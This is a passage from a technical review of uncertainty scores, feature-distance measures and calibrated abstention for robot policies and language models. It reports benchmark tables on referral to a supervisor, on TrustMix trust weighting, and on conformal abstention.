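| Score | Task ranking | Success after 75 requests | Referral, all tasks | Referral within tasks | Scoring time, GPU-minutes |
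|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 0.77 | 65.7% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| KV-DEC | 0.75 | 61.8% | 0.51 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| VFD | 0.75 | 61.9% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 38.8 |
| GU | 0.66 | 64.4% | 0.42 | 0.06 | 13.8 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | – | 0.52 | 0 | – |

The heads performed about as well as the ensembles and took much less computation. KV-CTX scored 500 starting situations almost 50 times faster than VFD. Choosing demonstrations with KV-CTX added about one GPU-minute per round, compared with 44 for VFD, mostly for fine-tuning the second policy.

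All the scores led to better policies than random requests, which reached 54.7%. With the heads, all 75 requests returned new demonstrations, because a demonstration's variance falls almost to zero once the head includes it. With VFD, some requests repeated demonstrations the policy already had, so only 69 on average were new. Part of the heads' success may come from avoiding repeats rather than choosing better among new demonstrations. VFD also scored below the 67.1% originally reported for it, so the comparison may understate its performance.

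#### What the benchmark rewards

The last row of the table gives results for a trivial score that rates a task as more uncertain the fewer demonstrations it has. This score ranked tasks and guided referral at least as well as every uncertainty score. Before any requests, the policy almost always failed the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts on the other three, so a score had to do little more than separate these two groups to perform well.

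Counting demonstrations cannot replace a distance score in practice, because it requires task labels and cannot rate a new scene. But it shows that the standard benchmark mainly tests whether a score separates covered tasks from uncovered ones.

Within a task, referring situations by any of the scores was barely better than referring them at random, partly because the outcomes were noisy. After ten rounds of random requests, 44% of the variance in success came from differences between repeated attempts at the same starting situation, and only 20% to 25% came from lasting differences between starting situations of the same task. Even ranking situations by the supervisor's observed gain in one attempt, then testing on two others, reached only 0.27. The KV-CTX and VFD rankings within tasks correlated at only about 0.26, and the outcomes were too noisy to show which ranking was more useful.

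### Changing the camera, instruction or state

Keller and colleagues altered one input at a time to create larger differences within tasks. They trained new policies on all ten tasks and fitted the heads to every tenth frame of the demonstrations, about 10,000 frames. They also added heads that each read a single input, such as one camera, the instruction or the position readings, before the backbone mixes the inputs.

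The table gives the AUROC for telling altered starting situations from unaltered ones within a task. The first column of numbers is for the head that reads the altered input:

| Change | Single-input head | KV-CTX | KV-DEC | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Workspace camera moved 4 cm and turned 6° | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Wrist image blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
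| Reported arm position off by 3 cm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Another task's instruction, its objects absent | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Average over 17 changes | – | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The wrong arm position is a masked difference. The eight position readings are among the 2,888 numbers KV-CTX receives, but the error is undetectable after KV-CTX reduces their dimension and computes a distance. The head that receives only those eight readings detects the error perfectly.

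By contrast, single-input heads miss the mismatched instruction because the instruction and the scene are each familiar. Only heads that use the mixed features can detect the unfamiliar combination. Using both kinds of head would cover both cases, and the single-input heads might also help an operator decide whether to check a camera or rephrase a request, though Keller and colleagues did not test that use.

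The heads also detected changes that began while the robot was moving. Over the 50 steps after a change, the average AUROC was 0.80 for KV-CTX, 0.79 for KV-DEC and 0.76 for VFD.

#### When unfamiliarity helps referral

For the referral test, Keller and colleagues trained a new supervisor on altered inputs, such as paraphrased instructions and blank wrist images. Referral within tasks now worked much better, at 0.46 for KV-DEC and 0.40 for both KV-CTX and VFD.

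The supervisor and the original policy both succeeded 79% of the time on unaltered inputs, but the supervisor's advantage on altered inputs varied widely. With a blank wrist image, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the original policy always failed. With strong paraphrases, the supervisor succeeded 58% of the time and the original policy 13%. Moving the camera hurt both about equally, so referring cases to the supervisor helped little. When an object hid most of the target, the supervisor's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original policy's.

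The test favours referring unfamiliar cases because the supervisor had trained on the same kinds of change. A human helper might have a similar advantage on a paraphrased instruction, but not necessarily on every unfamiliar input.

#### Why unfamiliarity does not imply failure

Changes that were easier to detect also tended to cause more failures, with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.79. However, among the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 points and others caused complete failure. Some changes to the scene were only moderately detectable but lowered the success rate by about 40 points. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score without any observed loss of success.

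Keller and colleagues explain that the variance measures how well the demonstrations cover an input and uses no information about outcomes. The policy may still generalize to an uncovered input, or fail on a covered one because it never learned the demonstrated behaviour properly.

The study tests only one small policy in simulation, and its supervisor started each task from the beginning instead of taking over midway. It also doesn't compare the heads with a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score on the same features, so it gives no evidence that the Gaussian process itself is necessary.

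### Trusting the model less with distance

A system without a helper can still make its predictions more cautious as inputs become less familiar. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, combine a trained model's prediction p_f with a fallback p_0:

p(y | x) = T(x) p_f(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) p_0(y | x)

The trust T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the label-free Mahalanobis distance, usually averaged over several layers. A small network with positive weights computes the trust, which guarantees that it never rises as distance grows and eventually falls to zero. For numerical predictions, the default fallback is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the model's predictions on the training data. For classification, the method mixes logits instead of probabilities.

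Suppose the model predicts 6 with variance 1, and the fallback has mean 2 and variance 4. With T = 0.9, the mixture has mean 5.6 and variance 2.7. With T = 0.1, it has mean 2.4 and variance 5.1.

TrustMix uses held-out ID data to learn how fast trust should fall with distance, without any OOD examples. This is possible because some ID inputs are farther out than others, and the model tends to do worse on the farther ones. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant validation examples, performance on shifted data usually fell much more than when they removed the same number at random.

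Among the real datasets with numerical targets, the gains were largest on face photographs with artificial corruptions. The median negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the true value a lower probability, fell from 8.36 to 1.57. A simpler method that widens the model's error bars in proportion to the same distance reached 2.12, so most of the gain comes from using the distance at all.

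On corrupted ImageNet photographs, a ViT-B/16 had a calibration error of 0.021 with TrustMix, 0.028 without correction and 0.101 with temperature scaling. TrustMix didn't worsen calibration as temperature scaling did, but its improvement over the uncorrected model was within the margin of error, and its log-likelihood was no better.

Ziomek and colleagues also measured how well distance predicts the model's loss on individual inputs. The rank correlation was positive on all nine tasks, but ranged from 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power to 0.49 for the face photographs. It was 0.39 for the ViT. TrustMix always gives two inputs at the same distance the same trust, so when the correlation is weak, it also lowers the confidence of many correct predictions unnecessarily.

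Most of these models had no large-scale pretraining. The face and CIFAR models, for example, started from random weights, so the results are better evidence about distance as a signal than about the features of large backbones.

### Scores that learn from errors

If the goal is to catch errors, a system can learn to predict them directly. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with feature distance. The paper's robot policy looks up similar demonstrations at every step and uses them as examples. The system then either carries out the policy's action or asks an expert policy for one.

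The predictor reads the policy's internal features and estimates how far the policy's action will be from the expert's. Training included misleading demonstrations from the wrong task, but the target was always the action error. Unusual demonstrations should therefore not raise the estimate if the policy still acts correctly.

To set the threshold for asking for help, they ran the robot on calibration tasks with each candidate threshold and kept those with few enough failures to rule out a failure rate above the target. For example, with 200 runs and a target of 20%, a single candidate tested at the 5% level would pass with up to 30 failures. Among the thresholds that passed, they chose the one that made the robot ask least often.

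These are averages over four LIBERO benchmarks with the policy π0-FAST:

| When the robot asks | Success | Share of steps with expert help |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| High DINOv2 distance | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| High entropy of the policy's actions | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| High predicted action error | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Feature distance led to more requests for help and fewer successes than the learned predictor. It also missed its target success rate on two of the four benchmarks, once by 7.4 points. It was probably still better than asking at random, which would have a success rate of about 66% with the same rate of requests, assuming its gain grew in proportion to that rate.

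The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from errors, because the two scores use different features. The distance score used features from a separate frozen DINOv2 and only one camera, without whitening. A whitened distance on the policy's own features, like KV-DEC, might have done better.

#### Abstention in language models

A filter on frozen Qwen3 features, like those Barkley and colleagues tested, can detect an unsupported request, but it cannot predict whether the model will answer a supported one correctly. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by letting a model reply "I don't know" when an uncertainty score is too high.

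They set the threshold on n calibration questions so that the model answers at least a share 1 − α of new questions. If c of the n calibration answers are correct, and the threshold keeps a share of at least 1 − β of correct answers, then

P(correct | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n+1)) · c/n

Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 calibration questions right and answers half of all questions. A score that keeps 75% of the correct answers guarantees about 90% accuracy on the answered questions, while a score unrelated to correctness keeps 50% of them and guarantees 60%. The formula treats c/n as the exact probability of a correct answer, so the guarantee is approximate when n is small.

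The score uses three measurements of how a token's vector changes from layer to layer:

- how much the feedforward part of each layer, where models are thought to store facts, contributes to the vector
- how far the vector turns
- how closely it aligns with the average directions for correct and for incorrect answers.

Xu and colleagues then compute two Mahalanobis distances, one to the measurements from correct answers and one to those from incorrect answers. A trained classifier combines these distances with the model's own confidence. They call the correct answers in-distribution and the incorrect ones out-of-distribution, but both come from the same datasets, so the distances measure resemblance to past errors rather than unfamiliarity.

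The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers by Gemma-3-4B. The density score is a version of Vazhentsev and colleagues' token-level Mahalanobis distance:

| Dataset | Density score | Best earlier score | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Simple Questions | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
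| GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

With abstention, the new score achieved the highest average accuracy on answered questions of the methods compared, at 75.0%. The new score uses a trained classifier, but adding one to the earlier scores often made them worse, so the extra training step alone does not explain the gain.

The density score was close to chance on most of the datasets, while distances that use labelled errors worked well. But fitting the distances and the classifier used 80% of each dataset, and the test questions came from the same dataset. Vazhentsev and colleagues' regression was much less useful on TruthfulQA when they trained it on other datasets, and this classifier could have the same problem. The accuracy guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions statistically, so it does not cover unfamiliar ones.
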